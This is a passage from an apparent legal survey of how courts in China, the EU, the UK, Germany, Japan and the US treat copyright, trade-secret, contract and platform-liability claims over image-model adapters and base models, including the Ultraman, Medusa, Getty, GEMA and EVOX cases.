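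In China, the sample pictures that a maker publishes may be protected even if the adapter isn't. The Beijing Internet Court describes a relevant case in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases. The claimant, Li, had made a portrait with Stable Diffusion by choosing a model, prompts and settings, and the defendant, Liu, used it in an online article without permission. The court found that Li's choices and adjustments made the picture original. That reasoning helps a maker against someone who copies the sample pictures, but it doesn't automatically extend to the numbers in an adapter.

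### Trade secrets

Trade secret law doesn't require human authorship. It protects commercially valuable information that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which could include a model's weights. Chinese courts have already protected several parts of AI systems as trade secrets. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, discusses a case in which a developer tested as many as ten thousand algorithms before settling on a combination of models. The court accepted that the choice of models and the weight given to each could be a secret, even though every model was public. In December 2025, the Supreme People's Court also ruled for the owner of secret training code and a labelled database for visual recognition.

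An adapter maker who sells pictures through a private service could make a similar claim. So could one who publishes the adapter but keeps the captions and training settings private, if an employee or contractor leaks them. Han Kun recommends keeping records of model choices, parameter changes and test data from the start, since these records can show what the secret was and how much work went into it.

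Publishing the adapter ends any secrecy in the file. Liao thinks that even Douyin, which never offered its model as a separate download, would have struggled to claim secrecy because a copy was on every user's phone. Trade secret law also usually allows people to take apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Liao argues that this exception makes less sense for weights, since extracting them can be cheap and gives the copyist a finished product. In support, Liao cites a Nanjing ruling against a tool that reconstructed confidential business data from published index figures at almost no cost. That argument might help a company if someone extracted its encrypted file from an app, but it can't help a maker who published the file for download.

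A Chinese speech-data company lost its trade secret claim for this reason, but won under Article 2. The company had collected 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin and published 200 of them under an open licence. Another data business offered those 200 hours on its site and used the downloads to attract members. The Beijing casebook reports that the Beijing Internet Court found no copyright in the collection, because its selection and arrangement weren't original, and no trade secret, because the company had published it. But the court treated compliance with the open licence as an important test of business ethics. It found that the rival had competed unfairly and awarded 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs. The decision was upheld on appeal.

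### The EU database right

The European Union gives the maker of a database a separate right that doesn't require creativity. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and can then stop others from taking all or a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. It is mainly available to people who live in the EU and companies based there.

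The argument for covering an adapter is that its file is an organised collection of numbers that cost money to produce, and that software can retrieve any one of them by its position in a matrix. If training legally counts as collecting information that already exists in the pictures, its cost might qualify as the necessary investment.

There are two strong objections to protecting an adapter under the EU's database right. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the right covers investment in finding and collecting existing data, not in creating it, and a training program appears to create the weights. The contents of a database must also be independent, meaning that they keep their value when separated. A single weight is almost meaningless without the others, unlike a phone number taken from a directory. An adapter therefore probably doesn't qualify. The captioned pictures used to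 train it might, but someone who copies only the adapter hasn't necessarily taken those pictures.

Other European rights also suit trained models poorly. *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案* (邵, 2025), a study of EU protection for large AI models, concludes that copyright is unsuitable and that patents can protect a model only in particular applications. Someone publishing a style adapter made with a standard method would be unlikely to choose a patent.

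### Contract

A contract can restrict the use of something that no intellectual property right protects. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence that limited commercial use of a telephone directory on CD-ROM, while assuming that the listings had no copyright. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database without copyright or database protection could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. An adapter maker could therefore require buyers to agree not to resell the file, and sue a buyer who breaks the agreement.

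The main weakness of a contract is that it normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a buyer uploads the adapter elsewhere, someone who downloads that copy without seeing the terms may not be bound by them, whereas copyright would bind that person without any agreement. Liao notes that contracts would be hard to police for Alibaba's open Qwen models, which people had downloaded more than 600 million times and used as the basis for over 170,000 other models. Courts may also refuse to enforce terms that conflict with intellectual property policy.

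The maker's position also depends on the wording of the licence. If the licence only grants permission under the maker's copyright, and copyright doesn't protect the adapter, the user may not have needed permission. A licence that also contains clear promises by the user, such as a promise not to resell the file, gives the maker a stronger basis for a claim. The maker would still need to show that the user accepted those promises.

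### How far the ruling helps a hobbyist

Watermarks and weight comparisons help only a claimant who has a right to enforce. Suppose a maker in the United States publishes an adapter trained on other people's drawings, with no effective contract, and a stranger resells it. A LoRA-Key match might prove beyond serious doubt that the stranger sold the maker's file. But if the weights have no copyright and are no longer secret, the copying may be legal. In China, the same match could support an Article 2 claim and put pressure on the reseller to explain where the file came from.

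Someone who sells adapters in China could argue that their position is like Douyin's on a smaller scale. The law covers individuals who trade in goods or services, so the seller doesn't need to be a company. A reseller's identical copy is an even closer substitute for the original than Yiruike's filter was for Douyin's. The speech-data ruling is probably more useful to this seller than the Douyin ruling, because it protected a file that its owner had already published, from a rival that was doing something close to re-uploading it.

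An adapter maker would find investment harder to prove. Douyin paid artists and ran a long development process, while an adapter maker may have spent one evening training on eighty pictures. A court could decide that so little work doesn't create an interest worth protecting, although months spent drawing the training pictures or a record of steady sales would help the claim. The damages could also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Douyin received less than a third of what it asked for, and the speech-data company's award was about a sixteenth of Douyin's.

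A hobbyist who gives adapters away has a weaker claim under Article 2, which deals with unfair competition. The hobbyist may have no business to harm and might have lost only credit for the work. The copyist may not be a competitor either. Liao's examples are a researcher who publishes a model for non-commercial reasons and a hacker who extracts one to show that it is possible. A fan who re-uploads a free adapter would raise the same difficulty.

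The source of the training pictures could also weaken a developer's claim. Yiruike argued that Douyin had trained its model unlawfully, but the appeal court set this argument aside because Yiruike hadn't shown a connection between the legality of the training and the design of the parameters. Chinese scholars disagree about whether unlawful training should defeat a developer's claim. Liao thinks it shouldn't, but that the developer should be separately liable to the owners of the pictures. Under that view, a hobbyist could win against someone who copied their model and still owe damages to the artists whose pictures they used.

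## The Ultraman and Medusa cases: who is liable for an infringing adapter

Unlike Douyin, which had to find a law that protected its model, the owner of a famous character already has a copyright to enforce. The harder question is whom to sue when someone trains an adapter on that character. The adapter's maker may be a hobbyist with little money, and the platform that provided the training tool will argue that its users chose the training images.

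Two Chinese disputes over user-trained adapters ended with different parties paying compensation. In Hangzhou, a platform had to pay over Ultraman adapters that its users had made. In Shanghai, a user had to pay over two adapters of a character called Medusa, and the platform paid nothing.

### The Ultraman adapters

Ultraman is the hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise. Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, which holds copyright in the character, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology in February 2024, according to the law firm CMS. The defendant ran a website where people could generate pictures and train adapters. Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* translates the site's name literally as Tentacle AI.

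Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the training settings and published the resulting adapters. Other users could then add an adapter to a base model and type a prompt to get a picture that closely resembled the character. The site displayed these adapters and pictures on its home page and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

The platform argued that it provided a neutral tool with many lawful uses. It had built its service on other developers' open-source models, and its users had chosen and uploaded all the training pictures. It also relied on China's safe harbour, which can protect an online service from liability for its users' uploads if the service removes infringing material after a complaint.

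The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted part of this defence. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) reports that the court found no evidence that the platform had supplied the infringing works jointly with its users, so it was not a direct infringer. The court also said that such a platform doesn't necessarily have to check training pictures in advance. The platform could be liable only for helping users to infringe, and only if it was at fault. On 25 September 2024, the court ruled that the platform was at fault.

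### Why reliable output increased the duty of care

Pictures from a base model are hard to predict, so an operator often can't tell whether a prompt will produce a protected character. An Ultraman adapter removes most of that uncertainty because it draws Ultraman consistently. The court reasoned that this made infringement easier for the platform to recognise and prevent. The platform could check an adapter's name, cover and sample pictures once instead of judging every picture people made with it. The court added that other users could use a published adapter repeatedly, so the platform should have foreseen that infringement would spread.

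This argument works best for characters. A watercolour adapter may be just as reliable, but nobody owns the style it produces. A platform would find it much harder to judge from a few samples whether pictures from an adapter that imitates one illustrator copied protected expression.

The law firm Hogan Lovells describes several other reasons for the ruling. The character was famous, and infringing pictures were in plain view on the site. The platform earned money from memberships and points, and it rewarded users for publishing adapters. Its user agreement said it would not review uploads. The platform told the court it had a system for handling complaints, but the evidence didn't clearly show a complaint channel in a prominent place.

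After learning of the lawsuit, the platform blocked some of the infringing content and began checking uploads for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. That inference is harsh because it treats a sensible response to a lawsuit as evidence of earlier fault. But the case against the platform was strong without it, since Ultraman appeared on the platform's home page.

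### The award and the appeal

The rights holder had asked for 300,000 yuan, the deletion of all related models, pictures and data, and a site-wide block on the character and its keywords. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, about US$4,200, including costs. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the platform also had to delete the infringing pictures and adapters, stop offering the adapters and take effective steps against further infringement. The court refused to order wider deletion of users' uploads. Such an order also can't recall adapters people have already downloaded.

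The rights holder appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected this on 30 December 2024. It treated unfair competition law as a supplement that should not be used to judge conduct a second time when copyright law already covers it. Douyin, by contrast, could use unfair competition law because it did not win under copyright law. The Hangzhou appeal court also found that users, not the platform, had aimed the training at Ultraman. It counted the measures the platform took after the lawsuit in the platform's favour, although the lower court had counted them against it.

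Lawyers disagree about what the case means for training. CMS calls it the first Chinese judgment to hold that training generative AI is fair use, and reports that the court preferred a lenient standard for training and a stricter one for output. Hogan Lovells describes a narrower statement, that fair use could in theory cover AI-generated images if there was no evidence that the technology used a work's original elements and harmed the owner's interests. Neither reading helps the maker of an Ultraman adapter much, because the adapter exists to reproduce the character's original elements.

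A court in Guangzhou had taken a tougher view of a different service in February 2024. That service generated Ultraman when users typed the character's name in a prompt, without any user-trained adapter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, report that the court held the platform directly liable and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. A platform therefore seems to have a better defence against direct liability when a user supplies the training pictures.

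### From twenty frames to two adapters

Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Chinese animated series based on an online novel. A user named Li captured more than twenty images of her from the series and used an AI platform's "Train LoRA" function to make two adapters. Both passed the platform's automated review, according to Chinese press reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*. Li then published the adapters, which let other users generate pictures of Medusa by adding one and typing a prompt.

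The rights holder sued both Li and the platform. The Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court ruled against Li on 3 November 2025 but cleared the platform. Li and the rights holder both appealed, and the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court dismissed both appeals. Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2026) dates that decision to 29 April 2026.

### What Li had infringed

The first court found that Li had reproduced Medusa's original expression for commercial purposes and had infringed the right to make the work available online. A case summary, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, traces the copying from the capture of the frames through the training, publication and use of the adapters. The appeal court agreed that Li had infringed both rights by training adapters on the images and then using them to generate pictures.

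Li's liability therefore covered the training as well as the pictures. The Hangzhou court took a lenient approach to training, but it was judging a platform, whereas Li had personally selected the frames and trained the adapters specifically to draw Medusa.

The court ordered Li to stop infringing and pay 50,000 yuan (about US$7,350), of which 30,000 yuan was for the rights holder's losses and 20,000 yuan for its enforcement costs. Li had to pay more than the Hangzhou platform, even though the platform's business was larger than one user's account. On appeal, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court considered the amount reasonable.

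The rights holder also claimed that Li had infringed its right of adaptation, which covers making a new work from an existing one. The first court rejected this claim because Li had not contributed enough creative input for the adapters or the generated images to be protected works. Li could still be liable for copying, since a copy, such as a photocopy of a drawing, can infringe copyright without adding anything original.

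This part of the ruling helped Li in court, but it would make it harder for people to claim copyright in their adapters. Li, for example, could not have sued for copyright infringement if a stranger had copied the Medusa adapters. The reasoning depends on Li's contribution, so it doesn't rule out protection for every AI-generated image. But Li, Wang and colleagues report that Chinese courts now demand better evidence of human creative control. In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim because the person who made the image couldn't provide complete records of how they had generated it.

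The Medusa rights holder's unfair competition claim also failed. The company argued that "Medusa" was an established product name, but the appeal court found that the company had never used the name to identify its goods.

### Why the Shanghai platform avoided liability

The Shanghai platform had given users notices about copyright, reviewed adapters before publication and provided a way to report infringement. After the rights holder complained, it removed the Medusa adapters, updated its keyword filter and forwarded the complaint. The first court decided that the platform had met its legal duties through these steps and was not at fault.

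The appeal court added that the service had substantial lawful uses and that the platform could not have foreseen or prevented Li's infringement. The Hangzhou court held that the platform should have foreseen infringement because an Ultraman adapter reliably produces a particular character. A Medusa adapter does too, so the two rulings are hard to reconcile on foreseeability.

| Factor | Ultraman platform | Medusa platform |
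|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Should have known, because infringing pictures were in plain view | Could not have foreseen or prevented the infringement |
| Promotion | Displayed Ultraman adapters on its home page | Had an anime section; the rights holder alleged that it recommended infringing adapters |
| Profit | Memberships, points and rewards for publishing adapters | Played little part in the reported reasoning |
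| Screening | Told users that it would not review uploads | Used automated review, which the adapters passed |
| Response | Blocked some content and began reviews after the lawsuit | Removed the adapters and updated its filter after the complaint |
| Result | Paid 30,000 yuan | Paid nothing |

The speed of the response explains the different results less well than it first appears to. Rouse refers to infringement notices, but according to press reports collected by the OECD, the Shanghai platform removed the adapters after receiving the lawsuit papers. If so, both platforms acted only after the rights holder had sued. However, the Shanghai platform was better prepared because it already had a review process.

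Fame doesn't fully explain the different outcomes either. According to press reports, *Battle Through the Heavens* was the first novel on its website to pass 100 million clicks, and the animated series topped Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025. A platform's staff might still have found Medusa harder to recognise from a list of adapters, because "Ultraman" is the name of one franchise, whereas "Medusa" is also a figure from Greek myth whom anyone may draw. The reported reasoning doesn't mention this difference, but the difference would affect any filter that relies on names.

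The clearest difference between the two cases is promotion. The Hangzhou court found that the platform had displayed infringing adapters prominently. In Shanghai, the rights holder alleged that the platform had recommended several adapters based on the series, but the court did not find the platform at fault. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the press reports, suggests that a platform could become a content provider if it creates a section for character adapters or steers users towards particular characters, and might then be directly liable.

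The two rulings give platforms a good reason to install an upload filter, but less reason to make sure it works well. According to Ma and colleagues, Chinese courts agree that platforms have no duty to check training pictures and prompts in advance, since this would be too burdensome. Yet the Hangzhou platform's refusal to review uploads counted against it, and the Shanghai platform's filter counted in its favour even though it had let both adapters through.

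A more demanding approach would look at whether infringement recurs. Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, argues that courts should apply the safe harbour to AI platforms by analogy with other online services. If a prompt reliably reproduces an infringing picture, Xiong thinks the required measures could include changing the model's parameters. For an adapter, deleting one file is usually enough, unless the base model has also learned the character.

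### Whether a watermark would have helped

The rights holder could find Li's adapters without a watermark because Li had trained them with the platform's own tool and published them from an account there, where other users could run them and see what they produced. The court applied the usual test of access to the original and substantial similarity. The frames Li had captured were evidence of access, and the generated pictures could be compared with the series.

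A hidden mark in the animation could have served as evidence against a claim that Li had trained only on fan drawings. If the mark were faint, detecting it might have required pooling many generated pictures, as in Kim and colleagues' test. The rights holder could have generated enough of them while the adapters were online, but it already had simpler evidence.

The claims against the platforms were mainly about what each operator should have known and done, which a watermark match after the event wouldn't have settled. Neither court required platforms to use a watermark detector, but one could have made a difference if the platform had run it on the frames that Li uploaded, before training. Those frames might have been cropped or compressed, but they had not yet been through fine-tuning. If a rights holder gave platforms a reliable detector, the platforms would find it harder to argue that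 they could not foresee infringement.

A watermark in the adapter would be more useful once pictures left the platform. If someone sold Medusa posters on another site, the watermark could link the posters to Li's adapter. Li had no reason to add evidence against themselves, so the platform would have to insert the watermark during training.

Existing methods don't suit this well. With LoRA-Key, a platform could add the same message to every adapter with little computation, but that message would identify only the platform. Adding a separate message for each account would take hours of extra training. AuthenLoRA would also be slow, because every user's adapter has a new style.

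### Japan's test of purpose

Japanese guidance puts more weight on why someone trained an adapter. *AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, which a subcommittee of Japan's Cultural Council (文化審議会) published on 15 March 2024, explains how copyright law applies to fine-tuning and gives LoRA as an example. The guidance isn't binding, and courts may interpret the law differently.

Its starting point is Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act. This provision lets people use works without permission, even commercially, if they don't intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in them or let others enjoy them. Data analysis is a standard example, so the exception covers much AI training. But it doesn't apply if enjoyment is even one of the purposes, or if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

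Under the guidance, a maker has an enjoyment purpose if they fine-tune a model to output some or all of the creative expression in the training pictures. One way to do this is to deliberately overfit the model, so that it reproduces its training examples too closely. An adapter trained on twenty frames of Medusa to draw Medusa would almost certainly fall outside the exception.

The answer is less clear when a maker uses a small dataset to strongly influence the output but doesn't set out to reproduce the dataset's expression. Under the guidance, the exception doesn't apply if the purpose was to produce pictures in which people can directly perceive the creative expression of the originals.

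The same question arises with an adapter trained on one illustrator's work. Copying only the illustrator's general style is not infringement, because the guidance treats style as an idea. But a small group of drawings may also share specific creative expression, such as the design of a recurring character. If the maker intends the adapter to reproduce that expression, Article 30-4 does not protect the training, even if the maker calls the file a style adapter.

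A court would usually have to infer the maker's purpose from evidence. Under the guidance, an occasional close copy is not enough, but copies can be evidence if they appear remarkably often, unless users deliberately prompted for them. Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, recalls that an earlier draft left out "remarkably". The subcommittee added the word after Ueno, a member, objected that companies might otherwise feel obliged to prevent all frequent copying. Reliable output, which increased the Hangzhou platform's duty of care, could therefore help to prove an adapter maker's purpose in Japan.

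Some Japanese experts reject this approach, arguing that data analysis always qualifies for the exception, whatever else the trainer intends. Ueno finds the guidance understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, already deals with data analysis that displays parts of the original works. That provision allows only minor uses, which would not normally include drawing a complete character.

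The subcommittee also discussed whether an adapter that floods the market with pictures in an artist's style unreasonably harms the artist's copyright interests. Its main view was that it does not if the pictures copy no protected expression. Some participants thought it could if the pictures replaced demand for the artist's work. The U.S. Copyright Office's view of market harm under fair use is similar to theirs.

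### What a Japanese court could order

An artist would often want the adapter deleted, as the Hangzhou court ordered. The Japanese guidance says courts will not usually order a trained model destroyed, because most models are not copies of their training data and can produce unrelated pictures. But if a model is very likely to generate pictures similar to a training work, a court may treat the model as a copy and order it destroyed. The guidance says this will probably happen more often when the maker trained the model to reproduce creative expression. A character adapter fits this description much better than a large base model.

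A hobbyist in Japan who keeps an adapter at home has another defence. The private-use exception allows people to copy works for AI training within their home or a similarly small circle, whether or not Article 30-4 applies. It doesn't cover distribution to the public. Someone in Li's position could probably train a Medusa adapter for personal use, but publishing it would be much riskier, particularly if a court treated the adapter as a copy.

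Japanese law normally treats the person who generates an infringing picture as the infringer. Chambers notes that developers and service providers can also be liable, for example if a model produces infringing pictures very often. A platform that trains or runs adapters therefore can't assume that only its users are liable.

### Developments since 2024

Japan does not appear to have revised the guidance. A government progress report from April 2026, 内閣府's *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026), mentions only a checklist that the Agency for Cultural Affairs published in July 2024 to explain the guidance to different groups. In September 2026, Chambers still described the guidance as the main standard for practitioners.

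In August 2026, the Japanese government published a separate voluntary code on generative AI and intellectual property. It asks AI developers and service providers to disclose information about their models and training data, or explain why they won't. A rights holder preparing to sue, or someone who has generated a picture that seems to resemble an existing work, can ask whether a developer used a particular work for training.

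Direct answers could spare artists some of the difficulty of detecting hidden marks in generated pictures. But the code doesn't require anyone to answer, and it may not apply to most adapter makers. A draft covered individuals and companies that had built a generative AI system and offered it to the public. A hobbyist could argue that an adapter is not a system, since it can't generate anything without a base model.

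## Getty Images and EVOX: claims against the makers and hosts of image models

Li had to pay for two adapters that drew one character. Getty Images and EVOX Productions, which both license photographs, have instead sued companies that made or distributed Stable Diffusion, the base model behind many adapters. The main issue in Getty's English case was whether a file of weights can itself be an unlawful copy of the pictures used to train it. If it can, an artist could sue a company for distributing an adapter even if the artist hadn't found an infringing picture made with it.

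### What remained of Getty's case

Getty sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) settled much less than both industries had hoped, because Getty dropped three claims shortly before closing submissions:

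- **Training.** Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.
- **Outputs.** Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples of infringing pictures, which gave Getty most of what it wanted from this claim.
- **Database right.** This claim depended on the other two.

The judge later dismissed all three claims, but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, to make clear that the court had not ruled on them. Getty continued with a trade mark claim and a claim that Stability had imported an unlawful copy.

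### Getty's name in generated pictures

Getty puts a translucent banner with its name, or the name of its iStock site, over the preview pictures on its websites. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with distorted copies of these banners.

Most of the hidden marks in the fine-tuning experiments disappeared during training, but Getty's watermark probably survived because it was repeated so often. Stability admitted that one training dataset included about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures. According to a technical summary that both sides accepted, training progresses most efficiently when many examples share a pattern. An illustrator can't repeat a mark on that scale, but if an adapter were trained only on that illustrator's drawings, every example would contain the mark.

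The judge found trade mark infringement on the basis of a few example pictures. They showed iStock banners produced by the first generation of Stable Diffusion, when used through Stability's own online services, and a Getty Images banner produced by the second generation. Getty had no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced either banner with later versions. The judge couldn't tell how often the banners had appeared in real use and called the findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty's separate claim about the reputation of its marks failed.

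Trade mark law protects signs that customers recognise, so a hidden 48-bit message could not support a claim like this. An illustrator's visible signature might, if registered as a trade mark.

A visible mark may also keep a picture out of training. Stability trained its second generation of models on data filtered for watermarks, and Getty's experiments with them produced no iStock banners. Some artists would rather have their work left out of training than have evidence for a lawsuit. But filtering can deprive developers of much of their training data. In an internal chat from February 2023, Stability employees described watermarked pictures as "half the data".

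### Why the judge found no copy in the weights

UK law allows a copyright owner to sue a business that imports or distributes an "infringing copy" if the business knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article from abroad is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights fit this definition. Stability had copied photographs to make the weights, and Getty said this was enough even though the weights contained none of the photographs.

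The judge agreed with part of Getty's argument. Stability had said that an "article" must be a physical object, but the judge held that an electronic file can be one too, since people now keep copies in cloud storage.

The judge then held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In a 2004 case about Sony's games, a court had decided that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs, even briefly, and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

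This conclusion depends on a point Getty had conceded. The technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some training pictures and produce nearly identical ones, but Getty did not claim that it had memorised any of Getty's pictures. One expert pointed out that a 3.44-gigabyte file of weights could not store a 220-terabyte training dataset. This argument would not help the maker of an adapter much, because an adapter has far more room per picture.

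Getty has permission to appeal. In a short High Court ruling on 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same judge accepted that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and that no court had considered it for an AI model before. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *United Kingdom*, lists Getty's appeal as pending.

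### Nine songs in a language model

One week after the London judgment, a German court ruled that a model's weights did contain copies. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics when given simple prompts.

OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset. The Munich Regional Court compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics and found that the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models must have memorised the lyrics.

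EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form". The court held that this includes lyrics that exist only as numerical parameters, even though no part of the file looked like a song, because people can perceive the lyrics with the help of software.

OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes when preparing a dataset. It held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, because they are no longer part of the analysis and they harm the author's ability to earn money from the work. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

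Different evidence explains much of the difference between the two courts' results. GEMA could show that the model had memorised whole passages of its members' lyrics, while Getty offered no memorised photograph. The courts also described model weights differently. The London judge treated them as the result of learning patterns, while the Munich court considered a pattern detailed enough to reproduce the original work to be a copy of it. No English court has yet ruled on a model shown to have memorised a claimant's picture.

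### What this means for a file of weight changes

Neither court had to consider that an adapter can't produce a picture without a base model. The adapter's maker could argue that a drawing exists only when the two files are combined, and that the base model supplies most of it.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. A compressed video file stores most of its frames as changes from other frames, yet it is still a copy of the film. If the base model can't reproduce a certain drawing but does so reliably with the adapter, the missing information must have come from the adapter. OpenAI lost in Munich despite the requirement for extra software, so an adapter maker there probably couldn't avoid liability by pointing to the need for a base model.

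The artist could check this by comparing pictures made with and without the adapter, as in the test for a hidden mark. Short prompts make better evidence than long ones, because a detailed description supplies part of the drawing. If the base model reproduces the drawing without the adapter, the copy may be in the base model, and the adapter may only make it easier to extract.

The table shows how each approach would probably treat an adapter trained without permission. The middle column covers the argument that the judge rejected and that Getty can now put to the Court of Appeal.

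| What the adapter has learned | High Court's reasoning | Getty's argument | Munich court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more drawings, closely enough to reproduce them | Possibly an infringing copy | Infringing copy | Contains a reproduction |
| A style, but no particular drawing | Not an infringing copy | Infringing copy | Contains no reproduction |

If Getty wins, the biggest change would be for style adapters. An artist would not have to prove memorisation, only that making the adapter involved copying that UK law would have forbidden. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a win could lead to damages and to court orders against distributing such models in the UK. Adapter makers choose the pictures themselves, so they would find it hard to deny knowing where they came from.

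The judge also made findings in case the Court of Appeal disagrees about the weights. Downloading a model in the UK would count as importing it, whoever starts the download, but using it on a foreign server would not, because the user never receives the file. On this view, an adapter shared for download would be more exposed to a claim than an identical one used through an online image service, although the import rule makes an exception for private and domestic use.

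Many adapter makers train at home. If someone in the UK downloads an illustrator's drawings and trains on them there, the illustrator can bring a claim over those copies directly. The location of the training, which defeated Getty's first claim, would then help the illustrator.

### EVOX's photographs of cars

EVOX photographs almost every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites. On 2 July 2026, it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in a federal court in California. Runway helped develop the technology behind the image model Stable Diffusion, DeviantArt offers an image generator built on that model, and Hugging Face hosts the model for download.

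In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), EVOX says it found links to 103,957 of its registered photographs in LAION-2B-en, a dataset of links and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. Because the dataset doesn't contain the pictures themselves, EVOX reasons that anyone who trained on it must first have downloaded them. The complaint also quotes Stability's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those". The evidence in Getty's case shows that this can't be literally true of every image.

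Three of the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on 12 October 2026. Their arguments below come from *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright disputes. Neither column contains findings by the court.

| Claim | Defendants | What EVOX alleges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt | They copied the photographs to train their models | Fair use, and too late; Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model |
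| Generated pictures | Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt | Their tools produce pictures substantially similar to EVOX's | The pictures share only a "look", and users make them |
| Hosting a dataset | Hugging Face | It copied, displayed and distributed 225 photographs | No answer |
| Contributing to infringement by others | All four | They supplied models or data that other people used to infringe | No intent to cause infringement; no answer from Hugging Face |

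(A fifth claim concerns the removal of copyright information.)

Whether EVOX sued too late depends on when the three-year limit for US copyright claims began to run. Stability says that Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, which would have given EVOX until October 2025. EVOX anticipates this argument by saying that it didn't discover the copying, and couldn't reasonably have done so, until July 2023. If the court accepts this, a complaint filed on 2 July 2026 is just in time. Artists who suspect an adapter of copying their work could face the same problem if the three years are counted from its public release.

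The second dispute is about style. EVOX photographs cars on a turntable in a white studio, with the camera at the height of the top of the wheel wells, grey reflections along the sides and soft shadows underneath. It accepts that nobody owns any one of these choices, but claims to own the combination. As examples, it sets its photographs of particular cars, such as a 2021 Ford Explorer, beside pictures that the defendants' tools generated.

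Stability answers that white backgrounds, camera height and lighting make up a look, which copyright doesn't protect. EVOX would have a good argument if a generated image of an Explorer matched its photograph in angle, framing, reflections and shadow together. If the images only look like professional car photography, other photographers could have produced the same result, and upholding the claim would give EVOX something close to control of a genre. An illustrator who sues over a style adapter faces the same difficulty and would do better to compare individual drawings than to describe a general style.

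EVOX's own complaint weakens its training claim against DeviantArt. It quotes DeviantArt's chief technology officer as saying that the company "did not fine tune SD [Stable Diffusion] at all". If that is right, DeviantArt may never have downloaded the photographs. EVOX could still argue that the finished model contains copies, as the artists did in Andersen v. Stability AI, but it would have to prove that the model had memorised its photographs.

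PayAuthors gives 11 January 2027 as the hearing date for the three motions.

### The claim against Hugging Face

EVOX's direct claim against Hugging Face concerns "Stanford Cars", a dataset of 8,144 pictures that people can download from the site. EVOX says that 225 of the pictures are its photographs, and that people have downloaded the dataset at least 90,000 times. The dataset contains the actual pictures, so this claim doesn't depend on whether a model's weights store copies of them.

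EVOX also challenges a possible defence. US law can protect a website from damages for what its users upload, but the site must first register an agent to receive complaints. EVOX alleges that Hugging Face did this only on 17 April 2025, after more than 5,000 downloads of the dataset.

Hugging Face did not answer the complaint in time. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions secures default in copyright suit v. Hugging Face* (2026) reported in September that the court clerk had entered a default, which formally records the missed deadline but is not a judgment and awards EVOX nothing. EVOX can now ask the judge for a default judgment, which would involve deciding the damages, and Hugging Face can ask for the default to be set aside for good cause. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*, a running list of news about the case, shows neither step in the weeks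 up to the October motions.

US law normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, with the highest amounts only for deliberate infringement. If the judge treated the 225 photographs as separate works, the range would be $168,750 to $33.75 million. An illustrator usually can't claim statutory damages for a drawing registered only after the infringement began.

A default judgment would be a poor guide to other cases, because no judge would have heard Hugging Face's side. EVOX's earlier lawsuit against Stanford University may be a better guide. It concerns ImageNet, another image dataset for AI research, and has already survived a motion to dismiss, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026).

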